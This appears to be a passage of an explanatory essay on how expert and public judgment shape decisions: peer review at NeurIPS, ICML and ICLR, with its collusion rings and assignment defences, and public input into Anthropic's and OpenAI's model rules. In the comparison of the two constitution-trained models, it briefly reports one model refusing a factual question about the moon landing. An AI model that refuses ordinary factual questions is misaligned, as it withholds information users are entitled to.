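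Questions of tone can't be checked this way. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many users found it cold, and Altman restored the old model for paying subscribers. OpenAI later scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it every day, according to Fortune (2026). Some of these users valued the warmth that had worried the testers. Their attachment could reflect a real benefit, an unhealthy dependence or both, and it is impossible to tell which from a thumbs-up.

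## Peer review at AI conferences

OpenAI let users' reactions override its expert testers. AI conferences do the reverse: reviewers score the papers, but chairs decide which ones to accept.

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are three of the largest machine-learning conferences. Computer scientists often value a paper at a top conference as highly as a journal article, so getting a paper accepted can help researchers get jobs and funding.

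### How scores become decisions

Three or four reviewers usually score each paper and explain their scores. The authors reply, and the reviewers can then discuss the paper and change their scores. An area chair reads all of this and recommends a decision. At NeurIPS, area chairs make the initial decisions, according to the *2025 Area Chair (AC) Guidelines*. Each senior area chair supervises a few area chairs, tries to keep their standards consistent, and discusses every proposed decision with the programme chairs, who run the conference (NeurIPS's *2025 Senior Area Chair (SAC) Guidelines*).

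ICML has a similar structure. Kim, Deng and colleagues report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) that ICML 2026 had 24,661 submissions, 17,886 reviewers, 1,728 area chairs, 251 senior area chairs and four programme chairs. The conference accepted 26.6% of the papers.

This arrangement caps the reviewers' total influence, because even unanimous high scores don't oblige a chair to accept a paper. But the cap has no fixed size, since each chair decides how far to follow the scores on each paper.

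Reviewers know more about the subject than most visitors to a website, but conferences now need too many of them to vet each one closely. Many also have to review because they submitted papers themselves, so they judge work that competes with their own.

### How often decisions depart from scores

*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) ranks each year's papers by average first-round score and takes as many from the top as ICLR accepted. ICLR accepted 79% of these top-ranked papers in 2023 and 75% in both 2024 and 2025. The other 21% to 25% of accepted papers ranked lower.

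These figures overstate how often chairs overrule reviewers, because reviewers also change their scores after the authors reply. Arbuzov and colleagues found that these changes alone replaced 23% of the papers in the top 32% by score in 2024, and 26% in 2025. Score changes could therefore account for most of the difference, although the records don't show whether they came before or after the chair decided.

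Chairs also consider more than the average score. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that, among ICLR papers averaging above 6, the rejected ones had more varied scores than the accepted ones. One strong objection can apparently outweigh several favourable reviews. A single cut-off score would also be unfair to some research areas, since *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) found that scores and acceptance rates don't correspond across areas.

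NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that some area chairs argued for papers that the reviewers disliked, and that the programme chairs often agreed. It also reports that other area chairs found serious problems that the reviewers had missed, which led to the rejection of papers with high scores.

Complaints on social media make rejections of high-scoring papers look more common than they are, because authors with low scores seldom post about their rejections. *Survivors, Complainers, and Borderliners* (2025) found that the rejected ICLR 2025 papers discussed on Reddit had an average score of 6.53, compared with 6.45 for the accepted papers discussed there.

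### Bids, collusion rings and rivals

Before assigning papers, a conference may let reviewers bid for the ones they want to review. Software combines the bids with evidence of expertise, such as the reviewer's publications, into a similarity score for each pair of reviewer and paper. It then chooses the assignment with the highest total score.

A dishonest reviewer can use bids to get assigned a friend's paper or one they want rejected. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) simulated this with data from ICLR 2018 in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*. The reviewer with the eighth-best expertise for a paper never got it without bidding, but could guarantee the assignment by bidding dishonestly. Dishonest bidding gave even the hundredth-best reviewer more than a one in four chance.

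In a collusion ring, several authors arrange to review one another's papers and praise them. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021), a response to Littman's report on such rings, studies reviewer assignments that contain no review cycles. In a review cycle, each person reviews the next person's paper and the last reviews the first's. Jecmen and colleagues quote an account of investigators finding a group that had bid to review its members' papers at a computing conference. They also quote a warning that two or three determined opponents could block a new line of research for years by bidding to review every paper on it.

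A reviewer acting alone may also mark down a competing paper. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2016 experiment by Balietti and colleagues in which participants reviewed one another's art. Competition led them to review strategically, which made the evaluations less fair and reduced agreement between reviewers. In *Catch Me if I Can*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) also ran an experiment that gave people a reason to rank their peers dishonestly, and used the results to develop a statistical test for such behaviour. These experiments show that people will review dishonestly when they benefit from it, but they don't measure how often conference reviewers do so.

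Reviewers at a large conference gain very little by getting a competing paper rejected. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers in 2025. Rejecting one paper would free at most one place, and thousands of other papers could take it. The motive is stronger if chairs compare papers within a smaller batch, or if the reviewer wants to publish the same idea first.

### Capping the chance of getting a paper

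Jecmen and colleagues propose assigning papers partly at random, so that no reviewer can be sure of getting a particular one. Let F_rp be the chance that reviewer r gets paper p, and S_rp their similarity score. The software chooses the chances that maximise the expected total similarity:

maximise Σ S_rp F_rp

subject to

- 0 ≤ F_rp ≤ Q_rp for every reviewer and paper
- Σ_p F_rp ≤ k for every reviewer
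- Σ_r F_rp = ℓ for every paper

The programme chairs choose Q_rp, the cap on the probability that reviewer r is assigned paper p. They might set it at 0.5 for everyone, or lower for a reviewer who has worked with the author. No reviewer gets more than k papers, and every paper gets exactly ℓ reviewers. The software then draws an assignment according to the assignment probabilities, within both workload limits.

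Suppose three reviewers each take one of three papers, with these similarity scores:

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Reviewer B | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Reviewer C | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Without a cap, A gets paper 1, B gets paper 2 and C gets paper 3, for a total of 18. With a 50% cap, the software uses that assignment half the time. Otherwise it gives A paper 2, B paper 3 and C paper 1, for a total of 14. The average is 16, or 89% of the best total.

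Now suppose C wants to help a friend who wrote paper 2, and dishonest bids raise C's score for it from 1 to 10. C is certain to get the paper without a cap, but has only a 50% chance with it.

On the ICLR 2018 data, with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers, a 50% cap kept 90.8% of the best possible similarity. Similarity measures how well reviewers' past work matches the papers, not how good their reviews are. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) studied review quality at two venues that had used random assignment, a 2021 workshop and the 2022 AAAI conference, and found that the randomness lowered quality only marginally.

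The cap limits a reviewer's chance of getting a paper, but a dishonest reviewer who does get it has as much influence as before. The cap also applies to each reviewer separately, so it doesn't limit a group's combined chance. If a paper needs three reviewers and six colluders each have a 50% chance of getting it, colluders fill all three places every time.

Jecmen and colleagues therefore add a rule that no two reviewers from the same group, such as a university, may review the same paper. With random groups of 15, this rule did not lower similarity any further than the 50% cap already had. The rule doesn't help against a ring whose members work at different universities. Limits on arbitrary pairs of reviewers could help, but finding the best assignment under such limits is computationally intractable in general.

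In 2025, NeurIPS took the blunter approach of relying less on bids and more on automated matching, because of collusion rings and fake reviewer accounts. Its chairs think this probably added a different kind of noise to the reviews. Honest bids show which reviewers want to read a paper and feel qualified to judge it, and giving them less weight discards some of that information.

### Splitting authors into groups

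Xu and colleagues remove the incentive to mark down competitors. Their method divides authors and their papers into two groups. Authors in each group review only the other group's papers, and the method ranks each group's papers separately before interleaving the two rankings.

Suppose a conference has 25 places for 100 papers, which are split into groups of 60 and 40. It accepts 15 papers from the first group and 10 from the second. A reviewer from the first group can affect which 10 papers are accepted from the second, but their own paper competes only for the other 15 places. The process is therefore strategyproof with respect to a reviewer's own papers.

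The drawback is that some of the best-qualified reviewers end up in the same group as the paper and can't review it. Suppose the first of three specialists is the only person qualified to review the second's paper, the second is the only one qualified to review the third's, and the third is the only one qualified to review the first's. Any split into two groups puts at least two of them together, so at least one of the three good matches is lost. Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*, show that with k reviews per paper, a two-way split in the worst case keeps at most (k + 1)/(2k + 1) of the total reviewer-paper similarity possible without a split. This is two-thirds with one review and 57% with three.

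The measured losses are much smaller. On the ICLR 2018 data, Xu and colleagues' method lost about 11% of the similarity and Dhull and colleagues' lost 11.7%, compared with 16.8% for a random split. The loss fell to 8.9% when Dhull and colleagues removed 53 reviewers who each had more than three papers.

Removing prolific authors from the reviewer pool helps because co-authors have to be in the same group, along with all their other papers. At ICLR 2017, co-authorship linked 133 of the 489 papers into a single block. Without the 50 most prolific authors as reviewers, the largest block had 18 papers. But then the people who submit the most papers don't review any. The links are probably denser at today's much larger conferences, and neither team tested its method at that scale.

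More groups can recover the lost expertise. In a simplified setting where everyone submits one paper and each paper gets k reviews, Dhull and colleagues prove that 2k + 1 groups are enough to keep all of it. With three reviews per paper, that means seven groups. The conference would then have to make its decisions in seven separate pools, and a good paper could be rejected because it happened to be in a strong pool.

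Xu and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee that when everyone who reviewed two papers prefers the same one, that paper ranks higher. A method that always met this seemingly basic requirement would let some reviewers affect the position of their own papers.

Splitting authors into groups doesn't stop collusion, since friends in different groups can still trade favourable reviews. It also doesn't stop a reviewer from marking down a whole line of research they dislike.

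### Two committees, one set of papers

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. Each time, it sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees and compared their decisions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report both results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* In 2021, each copy of a paper had its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, and none of them knew that another copy existed.

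| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

A different committee would therefore have rejected about half the accepted papers. If the 2021 committees had accepted the same number of papers at random, the share rejected would have been 77%. The process had not become noticeably noisier since 2014, although the number of submissions had grown more than fivefold.

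Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. The 2021 disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16% if cases where one chair marked the paper as only just accepted or only just rejected are counted as agreements. But for 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous and reached opposite verdicts. Some authors also replied more fully to whichever set of reviews was kinder, which may have skewed the results.

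The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion. If their errors were independent, a little under 60% of the variation in average scores reflected a judgment the committees shared, and the rest came from the choice of reviewers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by the programme chairs who ran the 2014 experiment, attributes the inconsistency to reviewers' subjective opinions. Careful reviewers may still value different things in a paper, so better reviewing could remove only some of the disagreement.

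Reviewers' scores are good enough to separate strong papers from weak ones, but not to rank the papers near the cut-off. A chair who followed the scores exactly would often be accepting or rejecting those papers by chance.

More recent data suggest that the scores have become less informative. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a statistical model to ICLR's first-round scores and simulated a conference that accepts the top 32% of papers by score, with no chairs. A paper that many independent reviewers would place in the top tenth had a one in eight chance of rejection based on the 2023 scores, and a one in four chance based on the 2027 reviews posted by early November 2026. The verdict of many reviewers could itself be wrong.

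Most of the drop in accuracy between 2026 and 2027 came from having fewer reviews per paper and four possible scores instead of six. In the 2027 simulation, 21% of papers had an average score exactly at the cut-off. At a real conference, chairs would have to choose among these papers on other grounds.

Discussion makes reviewers agree more without making them more accurate. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper rose from 0.15 before the authors' replies to 0.33 at the end. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated such score changes without adding new information about the papers, the selection of papers got worse. A good reply does add information, so the real effect may be better. But NeurIPS's programme chairs noticed in 2025 that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private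 discussion, so only a chair who reads that discussion can discount those scores.

### Asking authors to rank their own papers

Authors know their papers well but want them all accepted. Under the isotonic mechanism, an author with several submissions ranks them from best to worst. The reviewers' average scores are then adjusted to fit that ranking with the smallest possible sum of squared changes.

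In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, Su and Su give the example of an author whose four papers receive scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3. The author agrees that the first paper is the best and the last is the worst, but thinks the third is better than the second. The closest scores that fit this ranking are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. The total stays at 22, so the author can shift points between papers but can't raise all the scores.

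Su (2022) proves that authors do best by ranking their own papers honestly if the benefit they get from a score is convex, meaning that each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before. The benefit from acceptance isn't convex. Suppose a conference accepts every paper that scores at least 6, and an author's better paper gets 8 and the other gets 4. An honest ranking leaves the scores alone, so only the better paper is accepted. The reverse ranking would change both scores to 6, and both papers would be accepted. Authors have to rank their papers before they see the scores, so ranking dishonestly is a gamble, but an author with one strong paper and one weak one might take it.

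*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) tested whether authors' rankings are informative. ICML collected rankings from 1,342 authors, covering 2,592 submissions. The researchers picked one review of each paper at random, adjusted its score using the rankings, and compared the result with the average of the paper's other reviews. The adjusted scores were substantially closer to that average than the original scores.

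The rankings also predicted citations. Papers that authors ranked first received on average twice as many citations over 16 months as those they ranked last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, authors had ranked 17 first. Authors may promote their favourite papers more, so citations are an imperfect measure of quality. The surveys were also anonymous pilots, so authors had little reason to misrepresent their views.

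In a NeurIPS survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, co-authors also disagreed about a third of the time on which of two joint papers was better. ICML averages the adjusted scores from all authors who submit a ranking.

In 2026 ICML began using rankings, but only to direct chairs' attention. Area chairs see whether the gap between a paper's original and adjusted scores is large or small, but not whether the authors think the paper deserves more or less. They can reread the reviews or recruit another reviewer. This leaves authors little to gain by lying, but it also limits how much an honest ranking can help, since a chair may ignore the signal. Authors with a single paper have nothing to rank, so they can't use the system. *Rejoinder* (2026), a reply to commentators on the ICML 2023 experiment, discusses such concerns about fairness and strategic ranking.

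### The OpenReview leak

Conferences normally hide reviewers' names from authors, which makes reviewers harder to bribe or threaten. On 27 November 2025, ICLR learned that a bug in OpenReview, its peer review website, exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed the bug within about an hour, but someone had already collected details of more than 10,000 ICLR submissions and circulated them online.

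In its account of the incident, ICLR says that outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes, and that some authors and reviewers may have tried to collude. People might have been exploiting the bug since 11 November, so ICLR couldn't tell which score changes were genuine. It stopped the discussion, restored every review and score to what it was before the discussion, and gave each paper a new area chair whose name had not leaked. The new chairs read the original reviews and the existing discussion, then judged how the discussion would probably have ended.

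The reset removed any effect of bribes or threats on the scores, but it also erased honest changes of mind, which are common. Arbuzov and colleagues found that reviewers had raised 30% of the scores on papers that reached a decision at ICLR 2025. Chairs could still read reviewers' comments about being persuaded, but reviewers who had not yet replied lost the chance to do so.

In a later retrospective, ICLR (2026) reported that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years, and took this as a sign that the approach worked. This similarity shows that the new chairs didn't ignore the scores, but not whether they chose the right papers, since chairs could keep to the usual pattern and still misjudge individual cases.

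The same leak required a much smaller response from ARR, which handles reviewing for conferences on language technology. ARR found nine papers whose chairs' identities had leaked and replaced those chairs. It also promised new reviewers for resubmitted papers if the earlier reviewers' names had leaked.

### AI-written reviews and new rules

Reviewers increasingly use language models, which can make it hard to know whose judgment a score represents. If three reviewers rely on the same model, they may make the same mistake, and the chair will read one opinion as agreement among three people.

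After complaints about poor AI-written reviews, ICLR (2025) restated its 2026 rules, which allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. ICLR ran two AI detectors on more than 75,000 reviews. When both classed a review as entirely AI-written, ICLR told the area chair, who could consider this when judging the review's quality. ICLR didn't discard such reviews automatically, because detectors make mistakes and a reviewer might have used AI only to improve the wording of a sound judgment.

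ICML 2026 ran a randomised experiment comparing two policies on reviewers' use of AI. One banned it altogether, and the other let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their text, but not to judge the work. Kim and colleagues found almost no difference in average scores (3.31 and 3.32) or acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%). In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one forbidden use.

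The experiment therefore suggests that allowing limited AI help does little harm to decisions. It can't show what happens when reviewers let AI do the judging, because both policies prohibited that and some reviewers in both groups may have done it anyway.

Conferences have also increased the penalties for poor reviewing. NeurIPS rejected 11 papers in 2025 because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. ICML warned in 2026 that it might reject all the papers of any reviewer or area chair who failed in their duties, and it offered free registration to the best quarter of reviewers. These rules encourage effort, but an innocent co-author can have a good paper rejected because of someone else's bad review.

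ICLR 2027 allowed each author at most twenty submissions, to limit the workload. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that such limits change how many papers arrive and who reviews them, but not how chairs turn the reviews into decisions.

### When the chair is wrong

Giving area chairs the final decision protects papers from bad reviewers, but a biased chair can do more harm than a biased reviewer because each paper has three or four reviewers and only one chair. NeurIPS had 1,663 area chairs in 2025, or one for every 13 papers, and more of them than usual were doing the job for the first time.

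A chair can also raise an objection that the authors never get to answer. Some authors complained about this in 2025, and NeurIPS replied that letting everyone respond would add weeks to the schedule.

The 2021 experiment offers some evidence that chairs choose arbitrarily. Senior area chairs and programme chairs chose which accepted papers to honour with a talk or a "spotlight", considering both scores and how widely interesting the work was. Among papers assigned to two committees, one set of chairs picked 29 and the other picked 25, with only three in common. The disagreement rate was just 8% lower than expected by chance, compared with 35% lower for ordinary acceptances. Picking a few outstanding papers is harder than deciding which are good enough, so chairs may be more consistent about acceptance.

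Programme chairs can also overrule area chairs. In *NeurIPS 2025 Area Chair Experience* (leimao), an area chair describes recommending two papers, with average scores of 4.25 and 4, that the programme chairs rejected. According to a note on each paper, the programme chairs decided after consulting the senior area chairs, who had ranked the papers. The area chair suspected that the conference had too many good papers to fit in. NeurIPS said that space had played at most a negligible role, because it had accepted comfortably fewer papers than its venue could hold. Neither note gave a scientific reason, so the papers' authors couldn't tell which explanation applied to them.

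Requiring a second chair's agreement makes it harder for one person to impose a bad decision. When reviewers and area chairs disagreed in 2025, NeurIPS often looked for agreement between the area chair and the senior area chair. After the leak, ICLR grouped its area chairs in threes and encouraged them to consult one another on difficult papers. Both measures take time. NeurIPS programme chairs could manually check many, but not all, of the decisions that departed sharply from the scores.

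It is still unclear whether chairs improve on the scores when they overrule them. The two NeurIPS experiments can't settle this, because each committee had different reviewers as well as a different chair. A conference could find out more by giving the same reviews to two chairs and comparing their decisions.

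## Public input on the rules AI models follow

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should behave, and each has asked about a thousand members of the public what such rules should be. The companies' staff can overrule the crowd, and they also choose the questions, pick the participants and word the results.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, a training method developed by Anthropic, an AI model compares replies using a list of written principles, called a constitution. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tested whether the public could supply the principles. Participants voted on the principles, rather than influencing the model one comparison at a time as paid raters do. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that written principles are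 more open to democratic oversight than traditional training methods.

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults in the United States for *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). They used a survey company to get a sample representative by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The invitation, quoted in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

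Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

After moderation, 275 statements remained. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, and reworded some others to keep them. Irrelevance was the hardest to judge. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything, but this removed a policy question, since an AI agent with access to email could report a crime.

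To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used a form of bridging called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants by their votes into two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to more than the 1,002 participants reported elsewhere in the paper.) A statement's score is

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 90% of each group agrees, the score is 0.81. If all of group A but only half of group B agrees, the score is 0.50, even though 82% of all participants agree. A "pass" counts against a statement as much as a "disagree" does.

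The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They wanted the two texts to be comparable and thought training was more likely to work with a text of similar length. This put the cut-off score at 0.723, or about 85% agreement in each group. The cut-off therefore depended on the length of Anthropic's constitution, and a rule supported by 84% of each group would have been left out but could have been included if that constitution had been longer.

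The measure also makes rules easy to block. If the votes were spread evenly over the 275 statements, each statement would get about 139 votes, roughly 49 of them from the smaller group. Even if everyone in the larger group agreed with a statement, 14 people in the smaller group could keep it out.

This protects a minority only if its members vote differently from other people on many subjects. Otherwise, the software won't put them in their own group. For example, blind participants who differed from others only on accessibility would be spread across both groups and outnumbered in each. In this case, the other participants were sympathetic, and the public constitution included a principle on accessibility for people with disabilities.

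Three researchers then merged similar statements so that an idea wouldn't gain extra weight because several people had submitted it. They also turned each statement into an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that each of these steps could make the principles less faithful to what participants wanted. The researchers gave every principle the same weight and left the model to handle conflicts between them.

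### How the public model differed

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by Anthropic and the other based on public input. The constitutions shared roughly half their concepts, but the public one put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. It was also more likely than Anthropic's to describe what the model should do rather than what it should avoid.

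The models scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. It matched the opinions of every American political group two to three percentage points less well, probably because it more often declined to give political opinions. It was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists believe the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

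Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. Their harmlessness scores differed by 22 points, so one model would win about 53% of comparisons. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it is unclear which model did better, because the score is "harmlessness" in the paper's text but "harmfulness" in its table.

Because everything else in training was the same, the public's principles probably caused the larger differences. However, the researchers could not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution.

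### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their answers in their own language.

OpenAI selected prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 of them, ranking four AI-written replies to each prompt and explaining the ranking. Participants didn't read the Spec or vote on its rules.

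OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure doesn't show that people approve of four-fifths of the Spec. Many of its rules are open to interpretation, so another model might have ranked the replies differently. OpenAI also says that GPT-5 Thinking's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it read the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from what the model had learned about people's tastes. More prompts about sex and politics would probably have lowered the figure.

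OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether this brought the Spec-based rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher inferred that participants would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. OpenAI didn't check with the participants that the proposals reflected their views.

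Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the survey couldn't reveal. *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's post by the consultancy OwnYourAI, gives three of the outcomes.

| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever its subject | Adopted | Clarifies the existing rule |
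| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of individualised political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needs more research and product work on safeguards |

The adopted change was small. The old wording already allowed general persuasive political content that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new wording adds that this applies to any politician, party or campaign. The other two proposals would have changed more of what users could get from the model. OpenAI says that the higher a rule ranks in the Spec's hierarchy of instructions, the less likely public input is to change it.

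### What merging leaves out

*CoVal*, a follow-up study by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), shows how summarising a crowd's views can hide its disagreements. In the same survey, participants had also rated criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The researchers used language models to remove unclear, contradictory or irrelevant criteria, leaving about 15,000 for 986 prompts. They published this full list for research, along with a core list of up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt.

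In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The full list includes stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The core list includes neither, but does include a warning about the legal risks. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core list often reflects the dominant views among participants.

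In a test with 982 people, the two lists correctly predicted the order of 75% and 76% of the pairs in the crowd's combined ranking of new replies. The core list therefore lost little information about what the crowd wanted overall. But the test can't show how much it lost about minority views, because a combined ranking mostly leaves those out too.

To score replies with the full list, Hitzig and colleagues multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Ten thousand raters therefore count for only ten times as much as one, which limits the influence of large groups but gives a lone rater a lot of weight. Only the person who added a criterion rated it, so someone who gave their own criterion a 10 would have as much effect as sixteen people who gave another criterion an average of 5. That would reward exaggeration if a company used these scores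 to set its rules.

### Which controls prevent manipulation

Staff could limit the public's influence at every stage of the two processes, but only some of these limits also make manipulation harder.

| Staff decision | Effect on manipulation | Power it gives staff |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing participants | Keeps out brigades and most fake accounts | Deciding whose opinions count |
| Choosing prompts or starting statements | None | Deciding which subjects come up |
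| Removing statements | Stops spam and abuse | Dropping unwelcome ideas as irrelevant |
| Merging and rewording | Stops repetition from giving an idea extra weight | Changing what a rule means |
| Setting the consensus measure and cut-off | Stops one side imposing a rule, but makes blocking easier | Deciding how much support is enough |
| Final adoption | Can stop a rule that a brigade has promoted | Refusing any rule |

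Recruiting the participants gives the most protection against organised campaigns. A campaign could urge a million followers to vote, but hardly any of them would be in a sample of a thousand. Community Notes gets similar protection from its random sample of raters. With a recruited sample, the company's final veto adds little protection against outsiders and mostly serves to overrule honest participants. The veto would give more protection in a survey open to anyone.

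Both teams published their data, which limits some of the staff's power. Outsiders can recalculate the public constitution with a different cut-off or check how participants ranked replies about politics. They can't check OpenAI's internal review in this way.

### Advisory or binding

The best argument for letting staff decide is that participants see only part of the problem. A participant may see no harm in a campaign message tailored to one voter and overlook that a chatbot could write a different one for each of millions of voters. OpenAI notes that its participants judged replies in isolation, for example rating erotica without considering children's safety.

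Someone also has to resolve conflicts between the rules. Participants may want a model to be both neutral and morally clear, as in the hiring example, and voting on each rule separately doesn't settle which takes priority. The researchers behind the public constitution left the model to handle such conflicts, but concluded that resolving them would need much more human input.

Protecting minorities is a weaker argument for company control. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that collective constitution-writing is a kind of majority rule, because the chosen principles also govern the model when people who rejected them use it. This understates the protection from group-aware consensus, which required broad support in both opinion groups, but the principles did still apply to dissenters. Company staff could protect dissenters by refusing a popular rule, but they could also refuse a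 rule that a minority needs, and users can't vote them out. OpenAI suggests that future work could offer several sets of defaults for people with different values, which would mean fewer disagreements had to be settled in one side's favor.

The case against company control is that companies consult the public but give it no power. In its post on the survey, OpenAI says that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. Yet according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose changes to the Spec, and a broad group from across the company approves them. Public feedback is one of several sources of ideas. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that when OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values in October 2026, it again said that it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries.

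Participants in Anthropic's experiment had more power than those in OpenAI's, but over a less important result. After the researchers set the measure and the cut-off, the votes determined which ideas went into the constitution, which governed a research model. OpenAI's participants commented on rules for a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but their answers only produced proposals.

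*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes a process that would begin with public education and a broad call for ideas, continue with focused deliberation, and end with a binding public vote to ratify or reject the finished text. The deliberation stage could deal with conflicts between rules. But people would have more reason to manipulate a binding vote than a survey, and opening the vote to everyone would remove the protection that a recruited sample provides.

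A company can also keep the final decision but explain its refusals publicly, as OpenAI did in 2025 and Meta did in part when it answered its Oversight Board in 2026. Critics can then hold the company to its stated reasons. OpenAI deferred erotica because it lacked adequate safeguards, so once it has them, it will have to allow erotica or give another reason not to. It refused tailored political content because of the risk of large-scale targeting, a reason that includes no condition the company could later meet.
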